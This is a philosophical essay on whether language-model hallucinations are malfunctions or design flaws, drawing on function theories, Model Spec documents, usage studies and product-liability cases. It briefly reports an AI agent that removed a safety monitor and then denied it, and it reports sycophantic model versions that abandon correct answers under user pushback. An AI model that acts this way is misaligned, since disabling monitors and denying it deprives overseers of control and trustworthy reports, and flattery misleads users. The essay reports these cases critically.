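Whether the known-name features misrepresented anything in the question about Karpathy depends on their function. If their function is to signal that a name is familiar, they were accurate, and the problem is that familiarity switches off the tendency to decline. If it is to signal that the model can answer, they misrepresented that. The same problem arises with the frog's dark speck. Neander's theory favours familiarity, because that is what the features respond to. Millikan's favours the ability to answer,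 because the mechanism that uses the signal needs to make the model decline only when it can't answer.

Even on Millikan's theory, the entity features may signal whether the model has an answer, not whether the answer is true. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that the smaller Gemma model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that steering the entity features still works on this false answer.

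On the selected-effect theory, the features did not malfunction on either reading, as far as anyone has shown. Nothing suggests that they had changed since training, and every faithful copy of the model would have the same weakness. If training mostly contrasted famous people with people the model had no information about, familiarity with a person was a good sign that the model could answer. A question about a famous person's lesser-known work would then fall outside the conditions in which the mechanism proved useful, as with Millikan's mouse under water. But if training included many such questions and the model still couldn't tell them apart from questions it could answer, the weakness is a design flaw, like the hoverfly's inability to react to images at certain speeds.

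A part could also malfunction in every copy of a model, if later training damaged it. Training for one purpose can ruin an ability acquired for another. Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning on factual questions, for example, ruined a model's mathematics. Similarly, post-training might first build a good link between unfamiliar names and declining to answer, and a later stage, meant to make answers friendlier, might weaken that link as a side effect. The link would then be like an injured organ, because it would be worse than the structure that training originally kept, even if all copies of the finished model were alike. One could object that the latest training determines the state a part is supposed to be in. That seems right if the later rewards favoured a weaker link, but not if the weakening was an accident that earned no reward.

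The same question arises for the late, weak signals in Nguyen and colleagues' models. If developers used right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing, training may have favoured signals too weak to prevent a guess, in which case the signals haven't failed. If developers penalised wrong answers more heavily than admissions of ignorance, the weakness is a shortcoming. At least some of the weakness is probably avoidable, since the best of the ten models let through 11% of the unanswerable questions and the worst 41%.

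On a causal-role theory like Cummins's, a part's function depends on which capacity of the system we are explaining. The known-name features have the function of turning off the default refusal when an answer is available if we are explaining how an assistant declines questions it can't answer, but of letting a citation through if we are explaining how it produces plausible citations. Cummins's theory doesn't rank these capacities, so we can use it to identify the part that led to a fabrication but not to show that the part malfunctioned. If damage left the features unable to distinguish names, they would lose the function of doing so rather than malfunction. Similarly, experiments can show that a signal is too weak to stop an answer, but calling this a failure of control requires a standard that the experiments don't provide.

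An assistant may also say it doesn't know when it could have answered. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which a system prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student, and a user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the system prompt, it gave the right answer. With the prompt, features for playing a child strengthened the features behind "I don't know". The reply was false as a statement about the model, but it suited the role, much as the sentence about Sydney suits the story in case 3. So if the "I don't know" features are active when the model could have answered, that alone doesn't show that anything failed.

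### What the training history would have to show

Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same directions changed how often the chat model declined to answer. They infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism. Google reports that Gemma 2's post-training included examples that encouraged refusals. The directions might therefore have a two-stage history, like a penguin's flipper. Pre-training could have kept them because they helped the model recall facts about familiar names, and post-training could have given them the further function of controlling when the assistant declines.

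Some evidence supports the earlier stage. In both Gemma models, certain parts that retrieve facts about a name attend to it more if it is familiar, and adding the "unknown" direction reduces this attention. But finding a feature in a base model doesn't show why training kept it, since it could be a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

To establish a selected-effect function, researchers would need to show several things:

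- Removing the features from a base model makes its predictions worse, and training strengthened or preserved them *because* they improved predictions.
- During post-training, the link between these features and declining grew because declining earned more reward than inventing an answer, and not because raters liked a modest tone.
- The training data contained enough familiar names with unknown facts to reveal whether rewards favoured tracking familiarity or tracking the ability to answer.

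To establish any of this, researchers would need to intervene on copies of the model saved at many points in training, not just on the finished model, and they would need the data and rewards used between those points. They could then remove the features from each copy, measure the effect on the loss or reward, and see whether further training restored the features. Outsiders could try this on Olmo 3, if it has such features, because the Allen Institute publishes every stage of its training.

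The invented court decision in case 2 would be a good test because, like the paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy, it is a well-formed citation. A familiar court or judge might suppress the assistant's tendency to decline, as a familiar researcher seems to. If training built that tendency in order to prevent invented citations, a part of the assistant has failed, even if the assistant as a whole has only the function of producing probable text. That part has malfunctioned only if something damaged it after training had made it work.

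## What the designers intended

Outsiders rarely see how a company trained a model, but they can often read what the company intended the model to do. If an artifact's function is whatever its designers intended, this may be enough to decide premise 2. Bergstrom and Ogbunu's claim that ChatGPT behaves as designed when it makes things up would then be about what people at OpenAI intended. Philosophers have interpreted those intentions in opposite ways.

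### Built to sound right

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's designers built it to produce text that looks like factual claims, without any concern for whether the claims are true. They call such text "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, and distinguish two kinds:

- **Hard bullshit** comes with an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. An example is a student who hasn't done the reading and writes as if she had.
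- **Soft bullshit** comes without that intention. Fania Pascal once told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she wasn't hiding anything about her purpose in speaking.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is speech made without concern for its truth and without an intent to mislead people about the speaker's aims. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, the paper argues, they match its design, which is to continue text in a likely, human-sounding way. Many likely continuations are true, but human bullshitters also say many true things. A rock doesn't care about truth either, so the paper adds that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks as if it could be true or false.

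The hard kind requires something like an intention to mislead, and their argument for it relies on function:

1. ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech.
2. Its developers refined it by a process much like artificial selection, and functions and selection can point a thing towards a result much as an intention does.
3. So if ChatGPT has anything like an intention, it is to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, not to convey facts.
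4. Passing for such a partner misleads people, because they take the text to come from something with beliefs and aims of its own.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also appeals to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. It argues that we predict ChatGPT badly if we credit it with a desire to tell the truth. It concedes that the case for hard bullshit depends on controversial views about minds and meaning.

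Step 1 is the weak point. The main support for it is that the system works by estimating likely continuations, but how a system works doesn't show what it was built to do. In a quartz watch, a crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second and a circuit counts the vibrations. Nothing in the circuit refers to noon, yet the designers meant the watch to tell the time. Artificial selection doesn't favour imitation over accuracy either. A developer who keeps the models that answer correctly is selecting for correct answers, just as a breeder who keeps the dogs that lead blind people safely through traffic is selecting for guidance.

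Hicks, Humphries and Slater also mention facts that count against their reading. They observe that companies want chatbots to replace search engines and assist doctors, where accuracy matters. They discuss attempts to connect chatbots to databases and to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, and object that the answers were still often wrong. That objection concerns the results, and the people who made these attempts evidently wanted true answers.

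### Built to give true answers

Samuel C. Wheeler III, an emeritus professor at the University of Connecticut, interprets the designers' intentions in the opposite way in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025). He dated his draft October 28, 2025, and the essay also appears on nonsite.org.

Wheeler asks whether the names in ChatGPT's answers refer to anything. Steffen Koch had argued that they do because the model picks them up from people who used them, much as a person picks up a name from other speakers. Wheeler objects that training treats people's posts only as data about which words follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without caring what Kant meant. He thinks the answers get their meaning and truth from the designers, who gave the model a proper function. In his words, it is "designed to yield true sentences relevant to particular queries".

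Wheeler's main comparison is with a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth and does what it is supposed to do. His printer likewise notifies him when its cartridge is running low. Wheeler also imagines an accidental duplicate of a language model, the software equivalent of Swampman. Because nobody trained the duplicate on what people had written, it would not provide truths, even if it printed the same sentences as the original. So if it printed "Sydney", it wouldn't have got anything wrong.

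The comparison is imperfect, because a thermostat has a sensor that makes its display change with the temperature. An assistant without access to legal records has no comparable way to check whether a court decision exists. Wheeler writes that the designers' intentions "succeeded", but that can be true only of the model's answers in general. A thermostat that displayed a made-up temperature whenever its sensor came loose would also be right most of the time.

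Wheeler offers little evidence of what the designers wanted, except that ChatGPT usually answers well. Developers' publications are better evidence.

### What developers publish

OpenAI has published a document called the Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version on October 29, 2026, describes it as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The Model Spec is now based on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

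An assistant can be honest and still be wrong. If every document in its training data named Sydney as the capital of Australia, it could honestly give that answer. The invented court decision in case 2 fails even the weaker standard of honesty, because the assistant presents the decision as known without good evidence for it.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also recommended "attempting to avoid factual and reasoning errors" and expressing uncertainty, in order to limit the effects of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), points out that this version separated "execution errors" from "misaligned goals", while the new one combines them as "failures originating with GPT". Mowshowitz would have kept them apart. For Hicks, Humphries and Slater, the problem with false outputs is the goal, since nobody built the system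 to aim at truth, whereas OpenAI treated factual errors as failures to carry out a goal that the model was supposed to have.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that one purpose of the Model Spec is to help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It classed truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, whereas a model may change its tone without one. On the same day, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, including tests of honesty and factuality, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

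Anthropic has a comparable document, Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. The difference may be small for false outputs, because an honest person can also be mistaken.

Companies have a motive to publish attractive principles, so one may doubt that these are their real intentions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before updating the Spec, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Such failures don't show that the stated intentions are insincere, since people often fail at what they intend. Whether a company gives anything up for its principles is better evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to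 GPT-4o even though the users who tried it had liked it.

A better reason for caution is that OpenAI can change its stated goals. It calls it "a serious bug" when training accidentally teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, but it may fix the mismatch by changing either the model or the Spec. It also tries to write the Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. If a company revised its goals whenever its product missed them, the goals would be poor evidence of what the product was for. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this with truthfulness, which it has endorsed in some form in each of these documents.

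If designers' intentions determine function, these documents are strong evidence against the strict reading of premise 2, though they don't show that OpenAI wants only truth from its models.

### Warnings about mistakes

Developers also warn users, usually in a line near the text box, that the assistant can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This wording implies that the assistant is meant to give true answers, because an answer is a mistake only if it was supposed to be right. The maker of a pregnancy test who warns that it can give a wrong result is likewise admitting that it sometimes fails at its purpose, whereas an astrologer who prints "for entertainment only" under a horoscope is denying that it is meant to give true predictions. The warnings on chat assistants are weak evidence on their own, because a company might issue them mainly to protect itself from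 lawsuits.

A warning can still change what counts as proper use. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, it adds a step to the use plan, which is to check the answer if it matters. A lawyer who files an invented court decision without looking it up has skipped that step. The warning also lowers the reliability that users can justifiably expect, which is the standard Floridi and colleagues use for dysfunction. But a warning can't excuse every failure, since a parachute that seldom opens is a bad parachute even if its label says it may not open.

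### A charm against illness

Suppose a craftsman makes charms that he believes ward off illness. If intention alone confers functions, warding off illness is the function of these charms, and every one of them fails at it. Baker's view seems to imply this, since she thinks an artifact has its intended function even if it can't perform that function. But none of the charms has to be defective, because each one may be exactly as the craftsman meant to make it.

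Vermaas and Houkes would deny that the charms have this function unless people could justify the belief that they work. This is more plausible, but it has an odd consequence. If every trusted authority in a community recommended charms, the belief might be justified, and the charms would then lose their function when medicine improved. On a history-based theory, the function of charms depends on why people keep making them. If people do so because charms make the wearer feel safe, that is their function.

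Hicks, Humphries and Slater could use the charm example to defend their position. They could concede that OpenAI wants true answers but argue that text prediction can't deliver them. On this view, OpenAI's wish doesn't give ChatGPT a truth-directed function, just as the craftsman's belief doesn't turn his charms into medicine.

Unlike a charm, which never wards off illness, an assistant often gives correct answers, and developers can measure which version gives more of them. Developers therefore have some reason to believe that an assistant can do what they want.

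The strength of that reason depends on the subject. A developer has excellent reason to believe that an assistant can name the capital of Australia, but much less reason to believe that it can list precedents in an obscure field of law from memory. If functions require justified beliefs, the assistant might have the function of answering the geography question but not of recalling the precedents, and its failure to recall them would be like the charm's failure to prevent illness.

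But an assistant can admit that it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues showed that changing the reward for such admissions could halve a model's wrong answers. So a developer can reasonably intend an assistant to give the lawyer a real decision or admit that it has none. The assistant in case 2 failed at this more modest task.

### Whose intention counts

The people who make a model don't all want the same thing. A researcher may want a low loss, while a manager wants more subscribers. Some of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish what people want to gain by making a thing from what they want it to do. A kettle manufacturer wants profits, but kettles are for boiling water. OpenAI similarly says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own initiative.

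Even what a company wants a model to do may not be what any one person intends. Dozens of people have written parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. Staff from research, legal, communications and other departments comment on it, and a group from several departments approves the final changes. OpenAI also says that nobody can keep in mind all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences.

In Wheeler's example, he and his son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and each gets messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message is about one of them in particular. Wheeler explains this by the general intentions of the bank's programmers, employees and customers. In the same way, an approved document can express what a company intends, even if no employee has thought about Australian geography or court decisions.

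But suppose managers approved a document that called for truthful answers and then chose which models to release by how long people kept chatting. On Butlin's 2021 account, the intention that guided production is what matters, and here that would be the wish for long chats. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does the user no good. Outsiders can't easily check this without the records of how it chose its rewards and releases.

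Other firms build products on the same models. Newsroom America describes a division of labour in which OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. The developers' intentions needn't compete with OpenAI's, because they concern the product rather than the model. One firm might make a detective game and instruct the model to play a murderer who lies about where he was. Another might connect the same model to a database of case law and sell it to lawyers. Both products would run on identical copies of the parameters, but the murderer's false statement would be a success in the game, while an invented court decision would be a failure in the research tool.

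### Nobody writes the weights

Nobody chooses a language model's billions of parameters one by one, the way engineers choose the parts of a kettle, and nobody knows what most of them do. The model can still have designers whose intentions matter. Brewers kept yeast for making beer for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. Developers who test several versions of a model and release the one that answers best can likewise meet the conditions of Vermaas and Houkes's theory. If a company found Wheeler's accidental duplicate, tested it and sold it for answering questions, the duplicate could get a function in this way too, although nobody had trained it.

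The lack of a blueprint matters more for malfunction. A technical drawing of a kettle gives the resistance of the heating element, so a repairer can check whether the element matches it. No document gives the right values for a model's parameters before training. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants, not how to produce it. An engineer can therefore show that a model's behaviour departs from the Spec without finding any part that departs from its design.

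A statement of what a product should do, such as the Spec, isn't yet a design. One could argue that the Spec is the design and training is the manufacturing, so a model that invents court decisions was made wrong, as was every copy, and case 2 is a malfunction. OpenAI's word "bug" fits this view. But suppose an airline orders a plane that can fly 15,000 kilometres, and the engineers draw up plans for one that can fly only 12,000. Every plane built to those plans would fall short of the order without being defective.

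For a language model, the plans are the choice of data, rewards and training procedure. Two of the reasons OpenAI gives for departures from the Spec are that training can't cover every situation and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Both are shortcomings of the plans. But if someone accidentally loaded the wrong answer key, or a storage fault corrupted the training data, the resulting model would not match the plans. Every copy would be defective, like a batch of kettles that a factory fitted with the wrong switch. Buda and colleagues would call this a design error too, but that seems right only if the designers chose the faulty data.

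### The court decision and the short story

If Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right about the designers' intentions, the invented decision in case 2 is a success, since it looks exactly like a real one. If Wheeler is right, it is a failure, and what OpenAI has published supports him. It is usually a design flaw rather than a malfunction, because the assistant is as its training plans specified. It is a malfunction only if something went wrong in carrying out the plans or in copying or running the model. (In case 1, the designers of a base model may want only good predictions and a starting point for further training, so "Sydney" need not be a failure.)

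The short story in case 3 is a problem for Wheeler's wording, since a model whose purpose is to yield true sentences would fail whenever it wrote fiction. OpenAI's principles avoid this because users can override the default of truthfulness with an explicit instruction, and a request for fiction is a natural example. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can also accept the story as normal, but only because it is convincing text, which would make the invented decision normal too, whereas the designers clearly want the assistant to treat the two requests differently.

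A user who asks for a story may still want accurate geography. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants its models to understand what people want, not just follow their words. A user writing a realistic novel set in Australia probably wants the right capital, so for her the sentence about Sydney would be a mistake.

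## What users use it for

Another novelist, with a story set in an imaginary Australia, might be happy with the sentence about Sydney. So perhaps an assistant is for whatever its user wants from it at the time.

The philosopher John Searle's view of functions seems to allow this. According to *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003), Searle thought that nothing in an object's physics makes it a screwdriver, because functions are always "assigned from outside by conscious observers and users". But this could mean that each user assigns functions separately or that a whole community of users does, and the difference matters for false outputs.

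### The same sentence for two users

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for a court decision about a passenger injured by falling luggage. The assistant replies that in Harlow v. Northern Coaches (1994), the court held the driver responsible. There is no such decision, so this is an instance of case 2. A screenwriter who wants a fictional decision for a courtroom scene types the same request into the same model and gets the same reply. This is a version of case 3. The two examples differ only in the user's purpose.

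If each user's purpose determines the assistant's function, the assistant failed the lawyer but not the screenwriter. This correctly describes who got what they wanted, but it is less convincing as an account of what the assistant was supposed to do, because the screenwriter never mentioned that she wanted fiction, and people who ask for a court decision normally want a real one. Similarly, a camera that doesn't focus has still failed, even if the photographer happened to want a blurred picture.

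Suppose the screenwriter asks instead for an *invented* decision for a film. The same sentence would then suit anyone who made that request. A calculator is supposed to show 5 for 2 + 3 and 6 for 2 × 3, so it is working correctly when it shows 5 to someone who meant to multiply but pressed the plus key. Similarly, an assistant could have one general function, giving people what they ask for, which requires true sentences for some requests and not for others. If the user doesn't state her purpose, it doesn't change what the assistant is supposed to do.

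### From one person's purpose to an established use

Someone without a better tool may open a paint tin with a screwdriver. If the blade bends, the screwdriver hasn't failed at its function, because opening tins was only the user's purpose. But if most painters open tins this way, shops sell screwdrivers next to the paint, and manufacturers thicken the blades to stop them bending, then buyers count on a screwdriver to open tins, and one that bends on its first lid has failed at one of its functions.

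What has changed is more than the number of people who open tins with screwdrivers. Other people now make, sell and buy screwdrivers with this use in mind. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, combines this social side of function with intention. On this theory, an effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if two things are true:

1. People have reproduced artifacts of this type partly because they did F.
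2. Someone with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

The first use of a screwdriver to open a tin met only the second condition. An effect can also meet only the first. Totem poles may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and the tribe may keep carving them partly because of this effect, even if nobody in the tribe intends or notices it. Sociologists call such an effect a latent function.

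Many users intend to get true answers from an assistant, so the second condition is easy to meet. The first condition depends on why people keep and copy assistants, which is harder to find out. We can start by looking at what people use them for.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, dated between May 2024 and June 2025. They used a language model to sort one message from each conversation by topic and by what the user wanted. No researcher read the messages, but the team checked the sorting method against human judgements on a public collection of conversations. The sample left out users who weren't logged in, had opted out of sharing their messages for training, or gave their age as under 18.

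The share of ChatGPT messages in which users sought information rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later. This category covers facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. About 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, such as a training plan for a particular runner, and by July 2025 another 24% concerned writing. By a separate measure, users wanted information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and were only expressing themselves in 11%. Fiction was the least common of the five kinds of writing request.

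Later studies suggest this pattern has lasted. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) still lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the latest from February 2026. Over three years, the share in which people sought information fell only modestly, while the share in which they expressed themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more. The participants were online pieceworkers who volunteered their histories for money, so they may not be typical of their countries.

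In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found a different balance in 37,845 conversations. Most users wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and translation was the most common single request. But the conversations come from WildChat, which offered free access to a chatbot in exchange for transcripts, and *How2Everything* (2026) reports that WildChat requests differ systematically from those in ordinary ChatGPT use.

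Uses also differ between products. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026. If people mostly use an assistant for programming, its main established purpose might be to produce working code, and code can fail to work without containing a false statement.

These percentages don't measure function. Most fire extinguishers are never used, but they are for putting out fires. A use can be established even if it is a small share of the total, as long as people rely on the product for it. The topic of a message also doesn't show how much accuracy matters to the user. Someone who asks for a more polite version of an email is relying on the assistant not to change the date of the meeting.

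Still, it would be hard to argue that looking up facts is an odd use of a chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues call this use a very close substitute for web search. Established use therefore counts against the strict reading of premise 2, that a language model is only for producing probable text, at least if "language model" includes the assistant. It matters little for case 1, because few people ask a base model factual questions.

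### Selection by the market

If users' choices affect which assistants companies keep and copy, then on the selected-effect theory those choices could give assistants a function. The argument goes like this:

1. Companies run more copies of an assistant, and reuse more of its design in later ones, if many people keep using it.
2. People keep using an assistant partly because its answers have been accurate.
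3. So the accuracy of earlier answers helps explain why there are assistants of this kind today.
4. So giving accurate answers is a selected effect of the product line, and therefore one of its functions.

This process is more like natural selection than pre-training is. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of parameters, whereas rival assistants exist side by side and compete for the same subscribers and chips. This competition seems to satisfy Garson's requirement that members of a population affect one another through common resources. Companies also copy their assistants. When demand grows, a company puts the same parameters on more servers, and when it develops a successor, it can reuse training data, software and grading methods.

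The argument does not depend on what the designers wanted. Even if Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that nobody built ChatGPT to aim at truth, users could have selected for truth, just as bees have selected for the colours of flowers without anyone intending it.

Step 2 is the doubtful one. People might keep using an assistant because it is fluent, fast or agreeable, and hardly notice whether it is right. Suppose one assistant gets 5% of factual questions wrong and another gets 10% wrong, but users notice only one error in ten. Someone who asks each 200 questions will notice, on average, one error from the first and two from the second. She probably can't tell which is more accurate, though she will notice every time if one is slower.

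The available evidence on user satisfaction does not remove this doubt. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to judge from a user's next message whether an answer had satisfied them. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones, and people were happier with answers to questions than with other kinds of output. But someone who believes a false answer will sound as satisfied as someone who received a true one.

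*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though a third of these said it happened rarely. This is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since people may keep using chatbots because they care more about convenience than about errors or because most answers are right.

### Accurate or agreeable

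Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide the most direct evidence for the objection. They set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and told two others to agree with users, one mildly and one even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions.

In one test, each version answered a question and then faced a user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version's final answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss three topics with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the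 baseline 4.41 and 4.26.

So a company that kept the version people rated highest would have kept one that gives up right answers more easily. But, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, this doesn't show that users prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and a debate about the working week gave participants little chance to discover which version was more accurate. Participants may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement.

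Two other results suggest that the market might still favour accuracy on many questions. The four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary test questions, where no user argued back, and people did not rate the more agreeable versions significantly higher than the baseline. Selecting models for user approval may therefore work against accuracy mainly when the truth is unwelcome. A lawyer who asks for precedents wants real ones, and will be angry if a judge can't find a decision the model supplied.

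A company could test step 2 by randomly assigning users to assistants that match in tone and speed but differ in how often their factual answers are right. If more users of the more accurate version were still using it after several months, that would support step 2. The company should also vary agreeableness while keeping accuracy fixed, to compare the two effects. To support step 1, it would need records of which versions it kept and why, since companies don't always keep what users like. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o.

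The experiment might well show that users select for both. An effect can be one of a product's functions without being the only reason people keep the product. Drivers, for example, choose cars for their comfort as well as their brakes. But if users select only for agreeableness, the market gives assistants the function of pleasing people. This could be a latent function, like the totem pole's, if neither companies nor users intend it.

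The result may also vary by subject, because users can select only against errors that someone eventually discovers. False claims about court decisions tend to be discovered when lawyers rely on them, while a false claim about a minor composer's childhood may never be. The market could therefore give an assistant the function of citing real decisions, and the assistant in case 2 would then have failed at that function. The invented decision would still not be a malfunction, since every sound copy of the assistant might have produced it.

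### What users can reasonably expect

Courts face a similar problem when a product harms someone. They need a standard for what the product should have done, and they can't simply adopt whatever the injured person had in mind.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a law on liability for defective products, sets a standard for judging whether a product is defective. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Software counts as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the law's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. What a person is entitled to expect depends on what people in general can expect rather than on what one customer hoped for.

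To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents and labels the product, what its intended users need, and its "reasonably foreseeable use". If a manufacturer can foresee that people will ask its assistant about medicines, the court must consider that use even if the manufacturer built the assistant for something else. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a more accurate rival would not by itself make an assistant defective.

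The test concerns safety, and the law compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. A false answer about a safe dose could lead to a claim if someone took the medicine and fell ill. The lawyer in case 2, who loses a client and pays a fine, would have no claim under this law, though other laws might help.

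American law addresses function more directly. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026), a US federal appeals court considered a rule that lets a court infer a defect without anyone identifying it. The rule comes from a widely used summary of American product liability law. The injured person must show that the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and that a defect present when the product was sold was at least part of the cause. An earlier decision that Porter quotes applies the rule to products that fail to perform their "manifestly intended function", which suggests a purpose that anyone can recognise, not one known only to the designer.

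Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford in the Virgin Islands in 2016 when, she said, its airbags went off for no reason and she crashed. The court accepted that this was some evidence of a defect but still ruled for Ford. Coates still had the car, and her experts hadn't done all the inspections they recommended, so she couldn't rely on a rule meant mainly for products that have been lost or destroyed. The car had also been through three owners and several repairs, and a defect could have developed after Ford sold it.

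It is unclear how this reasoning would apply to an assistant. The company may still have the parameters that produced a false answer, but users can't inspect them as Coates could inspect her car. It is also unclear whether an invented court decision is the kind of thing that "ordinarily" results from a defect. That is close to asking whether a false output is a malfunction, so the rule doesn't settle the question.

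### Warnings and Walters v. OpenAI

A warning can lower what people may reasonably expect. The best-known American case about a chatbot's false statement is Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the facts. Frederick Riehl, a journalist researching a lawsuit by a gun rights organisation, pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it had no access to the internet. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the real lawsuit contained no such accusation.

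Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Judge Tracie Cason wrote that ChatGPT "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information" (quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone at fault under the stricter standard for public figures. Third, he admitted he had suffered no damage.

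The first ground is weak support for the claim that ChatGPT isn't for stating facts, because the ruling concerned what one well-informed reader could believe about one output. People who are told that a source is *sometimes* wrong normally still expect it to be right most of the time. Riehl had more reason for doubt than a lawyer who sees only a general warning, since ChatGPT was summarising a document that it had just said it couldn't read. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) points out that the three grounds were independent, so OpenAI could have won without any warning.

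The second ground even counts against premise 2. In finding no negligence, the court relied on testimony that OpenAI led its industry in trying to reduce false outputs. A company that tries to reduce false outputs presumably doesn't think its product is meant to produce them.

### Why a legal defect is not a malfunction

American law distinguishes two kinds of defect that correspond roughly to malfunctions and design flaws. As Porter explains, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. If an assistant recommends a dangerous dose because its developers trained it badly, every copy may still match their design. The assistant could then have a design defect in law without malfunctioning in the sense that premise 1 requires.

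A product can also malfunction without being legally defective. A kettle that no longer heats water is broken but safe. The gibberish in case 4 came from a malfunction, but users are unlikely to be harmed by following an answer they can't understand. Under an older American test, described in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of an online law casebook, a product is defective only if it performed worse than people could reasonably expect given its "intended function" *and* was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

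If the airbag system in Coates's car wore out only after Ford sold the car to its first owner in 2002, the system malfunctioned, but Ford did not sell a defective car.

European Union law treats a malfunction as evidence of a defect. If an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to prove otherwise. The law does not define "malfunction". Gibberish would probably qualify, but an invented court decision might not, because it looks like a real one and even an expert may need to search the records to find the error.
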